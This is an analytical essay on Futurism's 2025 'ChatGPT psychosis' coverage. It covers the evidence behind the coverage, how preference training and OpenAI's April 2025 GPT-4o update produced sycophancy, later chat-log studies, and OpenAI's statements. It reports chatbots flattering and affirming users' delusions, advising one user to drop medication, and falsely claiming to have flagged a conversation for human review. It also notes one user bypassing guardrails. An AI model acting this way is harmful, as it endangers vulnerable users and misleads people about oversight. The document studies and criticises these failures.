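# Futurism's 2025 "ChatGPT psychosis" reporting and OpenAI's response

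## What Futurism reported and what evidence it had

ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, was the most popular chatbot in mid-2025. It ran by default on GPT-4o, a large language model, which is a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce likely continuations of what a user types. In June 2025 the technology news site Futurism ran a series of articles about people who had developed severe delusions over weeks of intense conversation with ChatGPT. Senior staff writer Maggie Harrison Dupré led the reporting. Some of the people in the articles lost jobs or marriages, and some ended up in psychiatric hospitals. Futurism adopted the phrase "ChatGPT psychosis" for what had happened to them.

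Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, which may show as delusions, hallucinations or disorganised thought. Nearly all of Futurism's stories are about delusions, which are false beliefs held with strong conviction despite contrary evidence. Involuntary commitment is admission to psychiatric care by legal order or authority, without the patient's consent. "ChatGPT psychosis" is not a medical diagnosis. Dupré said the same of "AI psychosis", the broader label that covers any chatbot, on Maximum Fun's *Depresh Mode Ep. 227 Maggie Harrison Dupre* (2025).

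The coverage mixes three claims that need different evidence: that ChatGPT affirmed people's delusions, that it made people ill, and that this happens often. The June articles support the first claim fairly well. Their evidence for the second is mostly what relatives and friends believed, and they have very little evidence for the third.

### The first article

Rolling Stone had published a version of the story a month earlier, on 4 May 2025. *People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies* (Klee, 2025) followed up a Reddit thread titled "Chatgpt induced psychosis", so the label is older than Futurism's series. A 27-year-old teacher had started the thread after reading her partner's chat logs. He had begun by using ChatGPT to organise his day, and within four or five weeks he believed that he had made it self-aware and that he was God. Other people replied with similar stories.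 One woman told Klee that her husband, a mechanic in Idaho, had first used ChatGPT to troubleshoot at work and translate Spanish. He now went by "spark bearer", a title the chatbot had given him for supposedly bringing it to life.

Dupré's first article, Futurism's *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions* (2025), came out on 10 June. It gathers about a dozen accounts, most of them a sentence or two long. A mother of two described a former husband who called the chatbot "Mama", dressed in robes, got tattoos of AI-generated spiritual symbols and posted about being the messiah of a new AI religion. Another woman's husband went to ChatGPT for help with a screenplay, and within weeks he was saying that he and the AI had the task of saving the planet from climate disaster through a "New Enlightenment". ChatGPT told a woman going through a traumatic breakup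 that she was chosen to bring a "sacred system version" of it online. She came to see it as a higher power that was arranging her life, with signs in passing cars and spam emails. One man became homeless and cut off everyone who tried to help him, while ChatGPT told him stories about spy groups and human trafficking and called him "The Flamekeeper".

The most specific evidence in the article is a set of screenshots from another man's conversation. ChatGPT told him that it had detected signs of the FBI targeting him and that he could reach redacted CIA files with his mind. It compared him to Jesus and Adam, steered him away from mental health support, and told him, "You are not crazy." Friends and relatives had given Futurism screenshots like these, and two psychiatrists looked at the material. Nina Vasan of Stanford said the chatbot was being "incredibly sycophantic" and was making the delusions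 worse. Ragy Girgis, a psychosis specialist at Columbia, said this was not an appropriate way to talk to someone who is psychotic: "You do not feed into their ideas."

The article also includes a case that Dupré's colleague Noor Al-Sibai expanded into a second Futurism story that week, *ChatGPT Is Telling People With Psychiatric Problems to Go Off Their Meds*. A woman said that her sister had managed schizophrenia with medication for years, then started using ChatGPT heavily, announced that it had told her she was not schizophrenic, and stopped the medication. The headline goes further than the woman's account. She described ChatGPT as confirming that her sister did not have schizophrenia and as backing up complaints about side effects, some of which her sister had never had. That is dangerous, but it isn't an instruction to stop treatment, and it reached Futurism third-hand, from the chatbot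 through the patient and then her sister to a reporter. Al-Sibai mentions other people who stopped medication "because AI told them to" but gives no details.

### Torres and Taylor

On 13 June, The New York Times published a much better documented case of that kind in *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025). Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT since the year before for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May 2025, after a difficult breakup, he brought up simulation theory, the idea that the world is a computer simulation. The replies grew longer and more rapturous, and soon described him as one of the "Breakers", souls sent into false worlds to wake them from within. Torres told ChatGPT which drugs he was taking. Its replies directed him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and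 have "minimal interaction" with other people, and he did. When he asked whether he could fly from the top of a 19-storey building if he fully believed he could, ChatGPT replied that he would not fall.

Torres gave the newspaper a transcript of more than 2,000 pages covering one week. He and his mother said he had no history of mental illness that might explain a break with reality. Todd Essig, a psychologist who read some of the exchanges, called them dangerous. The episode had not really ended when the article came out. Torres had caught ChatGPT lying and demanded the truth, and it gave him an elaborate confession, which he also believed. He now thought he was corresponding with a sentient AI and had to protect its morality.

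The New York Times also reported on Alexander Taylor, a 35-year-old in Florida who had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. He had used ChatGPT for years without trouble. In March 2025 he began writing a novel with it, the conversations turned to AI sentience, and he fell in love with a character called Juliet. In April he told his father that OpenAI had killed her. He asked ChatGPT for the executives' personal information and wrote about a river of blood in San Francisco. After a fight at home, his father called the police, then called again to say his son was mentally ill and ask that the officers carry nonlethal weapons. Taylor charged at the officers with a butcher knife, and they shot and killed him.

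Rolling Stone then obtained Taylor's chat logs. *ChatGPT Encouraged Man as He Swore to Kill Sam Altman*, Al-Sibai's summary of that investigation for Futurism, includes replies telling him that he should be angry and "should want blood". The summary also says that Taylor had stopped taking his psychiatric medication and had taught himself how to get around the chatbot's safety guardrails. This makes the case harder to interpret, because the worst replies came from a system he had worked to push away from its normal behaviour. When he wrote that he was about to die, ChatGPT did respond with crisis counselling resources, according to the transcript in The New York Times.

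### The 28 June article

Dupré's second long article, Futurism's *People Are Being Involuntarily Committed, Jailed After Spiraling Into "ChatGPT Psychosis"* (2025), has fewer cases and more about each.

The first concerns a man who had turned to ChatGPT about twelve weeks earlier for help with a permaculture and construction project. The conversations became philosophical, and he came to believe that he had brought forth a sentient AI, had "broken" mathematics and physics, and had to save the world. He stopped sleeping, lost weight quickly and lost his job. His wife said he had no history of mania, delusion or psychosis. She and a friend went out to buy enough petrol to drive him to hospital, and came back to find him with a rope around his neck. The friend called the emergency services, and he was involuntarily committed to a psychiatric facility.

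A man in his early 40s, also with no history of mental illness, told his own story. He had started a new, high-stress job and hoped ChatGPT could speed up some of the administrative work. Ten days later he believed the world was under threat and he had to save it. He remembers crawling towards his wife and begging her to listen, and trying to speak to a police officer "backwards through time". His wife had called 911. With the responders there, he had a moment of clarity, thanked her, and admitted himself to mental care, where he stayed for several days.

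The other two had existing diagnoses. A woman in her late 30s had managed bipolar disorder with medication for years before she began using ChatGPT to help write an e-book. She had never been especially religious, but started telling friends that she was a prophet who could channel messages from another dimension. She stopped her medication, claimed that she could heal people by touch, closed her business and cut off anyone who doubted her or the chatbot. She was still in this state, and apparently very manic, when Dupré wrote about her.

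The last case is a man in his early 30s with schizophrenia who, according to his friends, had also been stable on medication for years. He formed a romantic relationship with Copilot, a chatbot that Microsoft builds on OpenAI's technology, went off his medication and stayed up late. Copilot generated messages that said it loved him, agreed to the late nights and affirmed his delusions. In early June police arrested him for a non-violent offence, and after a few weeks in jail he went to a mental health facility.

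Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, who specialises in psychosis, reviewed details of the cases and some of the conversations for Futurism. He agreed that the people involved, including those with no earlier illness, appeared to have a form of delusional psychosis, and said he had seen similar cases in his practice.

### Who told the stories, and what reporters saw

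The cases are not equally well supported, and it helps to put the main ones side by side.

| Case | Published by | Account from | Record of the chats | Earlier diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenplay and "New Enlightenment" | Futurism, 10 June | Wife | None quoted | Not stated |
| FBI and CIA files | Futurism, 10 June | Not stated | Screenshots, quoted | Not stated |
| Sister who stopped medication | Futurism, 10 June | Sister | None quoted | Schizophrenia |
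| Permaculture project | Futurism, 28 June | Wife | None quoted | None, by the wife's account |
| New high-stress job | Futurism, 28 June | The man himself | None quoted | None |
| E-book | Futurism, 28 June | Close friend | None quoted | Bipolar disorder |
| Copilot user | Futurism, 28 June | Friends | Extensive logs, described but not quoted | Schizophrenia |
| Eugene Torres | The New York Times, 13 June | Torres and his mother | Over 2,000 pages, quoted | None, by their account |
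| Alexander Taylor | The New York Times, 13 June | Father | Transcripts, quoted | Bipolar disorder and schizophrenia |

The 28 June article quotes no complete reply from ChatGPT to any of the three ChatGPT users whose stories it tells. The replies it prints come from a Stanford study of therapy chatbots and from Taylor's logs. Pierre read some conversations, but Dupré does not say whose they were. In the permaculture case, the article gives the wife's description of what she saw on the screen, which she called "affirming" and "sycophantic", along with cruder terms. Dupré describes the Copilot chat logs in the most detail.

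Neither article cites medical records, a treating doctor, a hospital or a date of admission, and neither names any of the people who fell ill or the relatives who spoke about them. Anonymity is reasonable for psychiatric patients and their families, but it means nobody outside Futurism can check the individual stories, or find out about drug use, earlier episodes that a spouse never knew of, or whether the odd beliefs came before the heavy ChatGPT use. A psychiatrist who reads a transcript can say with some authority that a reply was the wrong thing to send to a person in that state, but working out what caused that state takes a history and an examination. Futurism does not report that Vasan, Girgis or Pierre examined anyone in the articles.

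In Futurism's articles, families with no apparent connection described the same progression from a practical task to talk of mysticism or conspiracy to a world-saving mission. The screenshots contain the language the families described. The New York Times also found this pattern in the case of a named man, with a very long transcript as evidence. These accounts aren't fully independent, because some people came forward after Rolling Stone and Reddit had given the experience a name. Still, the quoted replies make it hard to doubt that ChatGPT was affirming delusions.

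### The headline and the larger claims

The 28 June headline refers to people being "Involuntarily Committed, Jailed" after "ChatGPT Psychosis". Of the four cases the article tells at length, only that of the man with the permaculture project ended in involuntary commitment. The man with the new job went to hospital voluntarily, and the woman with bipolar disorder had not gone to hospital. The only person the article describes being jailed was using Copilot, not ChatGPT, and Dupré does not connect his offence to anything in his chats. She names Copilot and Microsoft in the text and prints Microsoft's comment. She also writes of "numerous" stories of commitment and jail, and later refers to "one of the women" whose husband was involuntarily committed, so there was at least one more such husband. But someone who read only the headline would think a ChatGPT user had been jailed, and the article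 does not describe such a case.

Dupré's articles are more cautious about cause than their headlines. In the first, she writes that the truth is "likely somewhere in between" obsession with ChatGPT causing people's crises and the crises causing the obsession. The relatives she quotes disagree. One woman said that ChatGPT "wasn't the only factor" but had accelerated whatever was happening to her former partner, while another person was certain that their loved one would never have got to this point without it. Elsewhere, Dupré's wording implies a stronger causal link than her evidence supports. She writes that ChatGPT "pushed" one woman into flat-earth talking points, and her repeated phrase "no prior history" suggests that nothing else could explain the illness. Yet several of the people had also been through a breakup, started a stressful new job, lost sleep or stopped taking medication.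 One detail in the earlier Rolling Stone article does suggest that the chatbot itself had an effect. The teacher told Klee that her partner's more extreme comments had eased since he switched to an older model. But this is a single anecdote, and he switched after she had convinced him that the newer model had problems, which could have helped by itself.

The claim about frequency is the weakest. Futurism states in the first article, "Online, it's clear that the phenomenon is extremely widespread," and begins the second with "many ChatGPT users". Futurism's evidence was Rolling Stone's report, a flood of strange posts on social media, one AI forum's decision to ban such posts, and the accounts that kept arriving while Dupré was reporting. Posts about godlike entities inside ChatGPT are not diagnoses, and a few very active people can write many of them. In both articles, Futurism also asked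 readers to send in their experiences, which is a good way to find cases but not to estimate a rate. ChatGPT had 500 million users at the time, according to The New York Times. The June reporting gives no basis for deciding whether there were 5,000 cases among them (one user in 100,000) or 500,000 (one in 1,000).

Dupré also writes that it is "virtually impossible to imagine" that OpenAI was unaware of the problem, and that a user who messages compulsively during a crisis is in many ways the perfect customer for a business that measures engagement. As evidence that the company knew, she cites public warnings, delusional posts on OpenAI's own forum, and a mother who tried to contact the company about her son through the app and got no answer. These are fair reasons to think that someone at OpenAI had heard of such cases, but they don't show what the company had concluded from them, and OpenAI's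 short statement to her mostly avoided the question. *Incident 1106*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, describes the same material more cautiously. It groups three of the Futurism articles with the one from the Times, says that chatbots "allegedly reinforced" delusional thinking, and lists Copilot alongside ChatGPT.

In July 2025 Dupré wrote about an online support group with around two dozen active members. When she returned to it late that year in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*, it had nearly 200, including people who had experienced delusions themselves, relatives, and a few clinicians and researchers. Michigan Public (2026) gave about the same number in January. The Human Line Project, the Canadian advocacy organisation that manages the group, had by then collected nearly 250 claims of harm, again from people who had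 sought it out. Some of Dupré's later sources spoke under their own names, such as Allan Brooks of Toronto, who spent three weeks believing that he and ChatGPT had cracked cryptographic codes with new mathematics. In 2026 she turned more to research. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) covered a Stanford-led analysis in March. According to Dupré, the analysis drew on hundreds of thousands of chats and found that chatbots frequently reinforced delusional beliefs. In June, *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (Dupré, 2026) reported on a proposed explanation of the spirals and the design features that may reinforce them. In October, *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Dupré, 2026) covered a paper linking extensive chatbot use to psychological harm and suicide.

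## How an agreeable chatbot can reinforce a delusion

Vasan called the replies in Futurism's screenshots "sycophantic". In AI research, sycophancy means a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when what it says is untrue or harmful. It comes largely from the way companies train chatbots, and researchers were writing about it years before the first reports of ChatGPT psychosis.

### How training produces agreement

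After its first round of training, a language model can only continue text. To turn it into a chatbot, a company trains it on examples of good answers and then applies preference training, which adjusts the model towards answers that people prefer. In the usual version, people see two answers to the same message and pick the one they like better. The company uses many of these choices to train a second program, the reward model, to give any answer a numerical score. The chatbot then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

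A standard formula connects the scores to people's choices. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows. The reward model learns scores that make these probabilities fit people's choices.

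Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user describes a shaky theory and raters prefer an answer that validates it over one that questions it 60% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices would score the validating answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training the chatbot to maximise that score pushes it towards validating every time, even though raters preferred the sceptical answer 40% of the time. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, but if that model gives both answers equally often and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the chatbot still maximises reward minus penalty by validating about 98% of the time.

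In practice, training combines several signals, which at OpenAI include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Whether people's mild preference for agreement makes a chatbot too agreeable depends on how much weight each signal gets.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI got the weights wrong in spring 2025. The fullest account is *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In March, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders began to get puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was helping them understand the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it while the company prepared its next update to GPT-4o.

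Engineers built many candidate versions, kept the few with the best intelligence and safety scores, and ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Users preferred the answers from a version that staff called HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH by hand and thought it prolonged conversations and validated users too much. Three employees said that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

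OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two post-mortems, gives a milder version of this. It says that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. By this account, the warning OpenAI overruled was vague, whereas the Times describes a specific one. Both accounts say that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks and that it relied on the favorable metrics. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022.

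The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

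The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked like an improvement on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's shorter post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. That fits the 60% illustration. A thumbs-up records what pleased someone in the moment, and a person who has just been told their theory is brilliant has little reason to press thumbs-down.

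OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which staff called GG and the company described as more balanced. But Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of those updates. The company did not go back further because an older version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

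So the rollback removed the worst version but left a sycophantic one in use. The faulty update, HH, also can't be the main explanation for the best-documented cases. It was available for less than a week. Alexander Taylor's conversations had turned to AI sentience before its release, and Eugene Torres first asked about simulation theory in May, after the update was withdrawn.

### How the loop runs in one person's chats

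A spiral can start with a slightly odd message or with fiction, which the chatbot affirms and builds on. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford-led analysis that Dupré covered in March 2026, describes a common pattern in which the chatbot rephrases and extends what the user wrote, then tells them that they are unique and that their idea has grand implications. The chatbot attached grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages. In one reply, it told a user that their thought was the kind that becomes "multi-billion-dollar IP".

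When the user comes back with a bigger version of the idea, the chatbot's earlier praise is already part of the conversation. A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the text before it. If that text already treats the user's theory as a breakthrough, the next reply is more likely to continue the praise than to break from it by calling the theory nonsense.

ChatGPT can also remember earlier conversations, so starting a new chat may not clear this away. In the exchanges Futurism obtained, conspiracies continued from chat to chat and included the names of the user's friends and relatives. Vasan thinks this reinforces delusions over time. OpenAI has acknowledged that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Some users carried delusions between chats themselves. One participant in the chat-log study got ChatGPT to write a ritual message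 meant to preserve its personality, then pasted it into one conversation after another.

People who might object drift away, or the user cuts them off, as in Futurism's e-book case. Allan Brooks, the Toronto man who believed he had discovered code-breaking mathematics, had a conversation with ChatGPT that ran to more than a million words. He escaped the delusion partly by consulting a different chatbot, Google's Gemini.

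*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes an analysis of Brooks's whole chat by Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI. When Brooks realised that ChatGPT had been reinforcing his delusions, it agreed with that too, and repeatedly told him it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI for human review, which it could not do. Adler found these messages so convincing that he contacted the company to check. He also concluded that OpenAI had software that could detect the excessive validation, but had not connected it to anything that would intervene.

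Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 chat messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm, and used a language model to label them for 28 kinds of behaviour. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. That figure is a little inflated, because the label includes simply summarising what the user said, which a good listener also does. The study also had no comparison group of healthy heavy users, so it can't show how unusual the figure is. A comparison group matters less for judging how the chatbots replied to people in danger. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56.4% of cases.

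*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same logs to study who was influencing whom. In its statistical model, every message that endorses a delusion raises the odds that later messages will too, and this effect fades with time. The model fitted the logs significantly worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user. Users had a strong effect on the chatbot's next reply that faded quickly, while the chatbot's effect on users was weaker but lasted longer. The largest accumulated effect was the chatbot's influence on its own later messages, which on average roughly tripled the odds that it would endorse a delusion. Users' influence on their own later messages multiplied their odds by about 1.5.

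This is the best evidence so far that the loop is real, and it suggests that agreeing with the user is only part of the problem, since a chatbot also tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. But the analysis relies on the order of messages rather than an experiment, and all 19 people had severe episodes and chose to share their logs. The labels also count only explicit endorsements. A user who types "go on" prompts the chatbot to continue the theory without endorsing it, so some of the chatbot's apparent influence on itself may come from the user.

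### What happens when researchers test chatbots

Futurism's 28 June article cited an earlier Stanford study as support. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models could safely replace therapists. A psychiatrist on the team helped write two test messages for each of five symptoms, with a yes-or-no question for judging each reply. In one of the messages about delusions, the user wondered why everyone was treating them normally when they knew they were dead. A reply passed if it told the user they were probably alive. The team also inserted the messages at different points in real therapy transcripts and gave the models instructions that summarised good clinical practice.

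GPT-4o and the largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models responded appropriately to the delusion messages about 45% of the time. Sixteen human therapists did so 93% of the time, but that figure covers all five symptoms. GPT-4o did much better on other symptoms, responding appropriately to nearly all the messages about mania and about 80% of those about suicidal thoughts.

The 45% figure is based on only two messages about delusions, and the scoring is strict. None of the models told the "dead" person that they were alive, but all of them asked to hear more, and failing to correct a delusion isn't the same as endorsing it. Mehta and colleagues note that flatly contradicting a delusion often doesn't work. Futurism described the model in the study as the most up-to-date one behind ChatGPT, but it was a November 2024 version that predated the updates Altman called sycophantic. The study does show that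 GPT-4o handled delusions badly before those updates. It suggests that sycophancy was the likely reason, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

These tests also used OpenAI's interface for programmers, and ChatGPT itself can behave differently. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another AI model play a troubled user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half of them in the ordinary chat interface. GPT-4o produced nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the programmers' interface as in the chat interface, where it still produced about three times as much as GPT-5, its successor from August 2025. GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

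The models differ more in longer tests. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent fifteen models the same 30 messages over 30 days, written as a stressed and isolated man who slides into psychosis. Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic, began to treat the situation as a clinical problem on day 3 and told him to step away from the chatbot, which the researchers considered premature. GPT-4o didn't treat it as a clinical problem until day 22. GPT-5.1 Instant did so on day 7 but never suggested that he take a break from the chatbot. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never treated the situation as a clinical problem. Each model had only one run, and because the script was fixed, the man's messages couldn't change in response to the replies. The study therefore measures whether a model notices a crisis but gives little evidence about whether it would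 make one worse.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 passages, mostly up to 20 messages long, from the conversation logs of 18 harmed users and had other models reply to each user message. The table gives the share of replies that endorsed delusions, claimed sentience or impossible abilities, or took up mystical themes.

| Model | Replies with delusional content |
|---|---|
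| Original chatbot in the logs, mostly GPT-4o | 86.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning | 70.0% |

The researchers chose passages in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so almost any second attempt would look better. It is therefore fairer to compare GPT-5.4 with GPT-4o's score of 50.3% when tested again, and the improvement is still large. GPT-4o also did worse on this measure than its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo. Newer and larger models weren't better on everything. Claude Opus 4.7 produced messages of affection or closeness about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The companies have since replaced these models with newer ones, which may behave differently.

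Chatbots still did worse in long conversations. When the researchers put another 350 earlier messages before a passage, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The researchers did not test memory between chats, so the figures may be too low for chatbots that have it.

Other work suggests a chatbot can interrupt the loop. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that adjusting replies to a running score of the user's delusional language substantially weakened the escalation. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), a set of tests with simulated users, one model refused to be a user's soulmate, recognised a veiled reference to suicide and kept urging the user to get help. But every model tested did badly when the user disguised plans for a cult as questions about running a retreat.

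### Do engagement incentives explain it?

Futurism called a compulsive user the "perfect customer", which implies a commercial motive. Vasan told Futurism that "The incentive is to keep you online", and described the AI as working out how to keep a person as engaged as possible. In the second article, Jared Moore, who led the Stanford therapy study, said the reasons are commercial, since engaged users supply more data, find it harder to switch to another product and keep paying their subscriptions.

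Another of Moore's explanations is that chatbots produce the response "people are going to choose over the other on average". This is ordinary preference training, and it would produce sycophancy even at a company that didn't care how long users stayed. The therapy study offers some support for this explanation, because Llama 3.1, which anyone can download and run without a subscription, did no better than GPT-4o on delusions.

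In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote, "Our goal isn't to hold your attention," and said it cares less about time spent than about whether people got done what they came to do. In the same post, the company says it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But the return rate alone can't distinguish someone who finds ChatGPT helpful at work from someone who comes back every morning to continue a delusional mission to save the world.

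The strongest evidence for Futurism's argument came out five months after its articles. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, return rates had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025, and HH scored well on them. In October, after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

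This is good evidence that engagement affected which model OpenAI released, but weaker evidence about why the model was sycophantic. The new training signal that OpenAI identified was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and nothing in the Times's investigation shows that the company trained ChatGPT directly on return rates or time spent. OpenAI also withdrew HH within days, despite its good numbers, and later made a less validating model the default. A user in crisis is also not obviously the "perfect customer", because ChatGPT subscribers pay a flat monthly fee. Someone who messages all night brings in no more money than someone on the same plan who asks one question a day, and costs more to serve.

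In the chat logs, Moore and colleagues found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Affectionate replies may keep people talking, but people who are already deeply involved are also more likely to draw such replies from a chatbot, so the logs don't establish cause and effect either.

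## What OpenAI said and what it changed

For its article of 10 June 2025, Futurism asked OpenAI whether it knew that people were having breakdowns while talking to ChatGPT, whether it had changed the chatbot's responses, and whether it would keep letting people use it as a therapist. In its first reply, which was three sentences long, OpenAI said that ChatGPT was a general-purpose tool, meant to be "factual, neutral, and safety-minded", and that the company had built in safeguards to make it less likely to reinforce harmful ideas. Futurism complained that this mostly sidestepped its questions, which is fair, since OpenAI answered the second only vaguely, by mentioning safeguards, and didn't answer the other two.

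### The longer reply and the charge of copying

OpenAI gave Futurism a much fuller statement for the 28 June article. The company said people were increasingly forming bonds with ChatGPT, which raised the stakes for vulnerable users, and that it wanted to reduce the ways ChatGPT might "unintentionally reinforce or amplify existing, negative behavior". OpenAI was conceding that ChatGPT might make a problem worse, but the word "existing" implied that the user already had it. The company also described how its models should respond to talk of suicide, and disclosed that it had hired a full-time clinical psychiatrist to study its products' effects on mental health.

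The company also pointed Futurism to remarks Altman had made on stage that week. He said that when conversations head down a rabbit hole, "we try to cut them off" or suggest that the user think about something differently. OpenAI may well have trained its models to do this, but it often didn't work. Allan Brooks's conversation, for example, ran to a million words without being cut off.

Futurism also asked OpenAI what people should do if someone they love has a breakdown after using ChatGPT. OpenAI did not answer. It could have given basic advice without conceding that its product had caused anything.

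In July, Futurism's Frank Landymore, in *OpenAI Is Giving Exactly the Same Copy-Pasted Response Every Time*, compared six of the company's statements, two to Futurism and one each to The New York Times, Rolling Stone, Vox and The Wall Street Journal. All six contain the same two sentences, with trivial differences such as "better understand" for "understand". OpenAI was clearly reusing text, but the headline's "exactly the same" is wrong. Landymore left out the differently worded reply of 10 June and quoted only the two shared sentences from the much longer statement of 28 June. The other outlets may have trimmed longer statements too. Companies often reuse prepared statements, and I think the better complaint is that nobody could learn from these two sentences what OpenAI knew.

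The hiring of a psychiatrist was the most concrete item in the June statement. Landymore wrote in *OpenAI Says It's Hired a Forensic Psychiatrist* that it was unclear how much influence the new employee would have. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis*, the Times's later investigation dated the hire to March 2025. So OpenAI had hired the psychiatrist about three months before Futurism's first article, though it disclosed the hire in reply to Futurism.

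### What OpenAI knew before June

Also in March, Altman and other leaders received the strange emails from users. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails put the new behaviour "on our radar".

In the same month OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a study of how ChatGPT affects users' emotional well-being. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily for a month. The chatbot's humanlike voice mode made no difference, though the researchers had expected it to. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. That doesn't show that heavy use caused the poor outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more. The study was not about psychosis, but it gave OpenAI a reason to look more closely at its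 heaviest users.

The study also gave the safety researchers the idea that ChatGPT could nudge people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The company set the idea aside for months.

OpenAI's investigations team searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not yet search conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. This complicates Futurism's view that the company must have known. OpenAI's leaders knew by March that some users were having very odd conversations, but they had no system for finding out how many. But Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told the Times that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."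 Years earlier, after users became attached to a companion app built on OpenAI's technology, she had tested the technology on questions about suicide and eating disorders and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

### The admissions of August 2025

On 4 August OpenAI publicly admitted to instances where GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". It called them rare and gave no number. The admission is narrow because it describes a failure to recognise delusions, whereas the published transcripts show ChatGPT adding to them.

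The company announced several measures in the same post:

- Reminders to take a break during long sessions, starting that day.
- Tools, still in development, to detect signs of distress and point people to suitable help.
- New behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions, so that ChatGPT would help someone think through a breakup without telling them what to do.
- An advisory group on mental health, youth development and human-computer interaction, alongside scoring guides for long conversations that it had built with more than 90 physicians.

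In *OpenAI Admits ChatGPT Missed Signs of Delusions in Users*, Landymore called the reminders a "bare minimum intervention" and compared them to the "gamble responsibly" line in betting adverts. I agree they look weak for this purpose, because the pop-up had a "Keep chatting" button that someone who believes they are saving the world is likely to press.

In Psychiatric Times' *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (2025), the psychiatrist Allen Frances welcomed OpenAI's promises but wrote that he had "absolutely no trust" in Altman or the company as public benefactors. He did trust them to protect their investment, and thought media coverage had shamed the company into acting. He thought OpenAI might do the right thing for the wrong reasons, which would be fine for patients as long as the pressure continued. His headline goes further than OpenAI did, since the company had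 admitted to missing signs of delusion but not to causing them.

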